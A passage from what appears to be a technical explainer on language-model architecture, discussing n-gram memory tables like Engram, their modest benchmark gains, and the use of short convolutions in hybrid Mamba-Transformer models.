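An n-gram table is the most extreme form of built-in locality in this section, because the phrase alone determines what the model retrieves. It resembles the counting models from the *Wall Street Journal* example, except that it maps each phrase to a vector the network uses rather than to a prediction.

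*Lngram* (2026) compares a mixture-of-experts model of about 2 billion parameters with versions that add Engram or a related design, all trained on 35 billion tokens. The added memory raised accuracy by 2.15 points on easy science questions, 1.40 on another science test and 1.32 on MMLU. These gains are no larger than the differences Allen-Zhu saw between random seeds. They may also combine two benefits, because the memory table both identifies the last few words and stores knowledge about them. For example, the table might use a person's name to retrieve facts that a convolution could never supply.

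### What current open-weight models use

Sieberling and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that, to their knowledge, the leading open-weight Transformers generally didn't include short convolutions. The experiments supporting them are recent, and the gains at the largest scales are small enough that a developer might reasonably prefer a simpler or faster design.

Large models also use short convolutions inside layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, whose standard versions contain one. Lahoti and colleagues note that several developers, including NVIDIA, Tencent and the makers of Kimi and Qwen, have combined such layers with attention. Allen-Zhu gives two examples from 2025, the 32-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next. In 2026, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and Transformer layers (NVIDIA, 2026).

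N-gram tables have also moved beyond research prototypes. According to *NGM* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses hashed n-gram embeddings with a context-dependent gate, much like Engram, and LongCat-Flash-Lite has a similar learned memory.

Hybrid models are popular largely because their recurrent layers need less memory and computation on long inputs than attention does, and the short convolutions come with those layers. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence about whether attention handles nearby tokens poorly.
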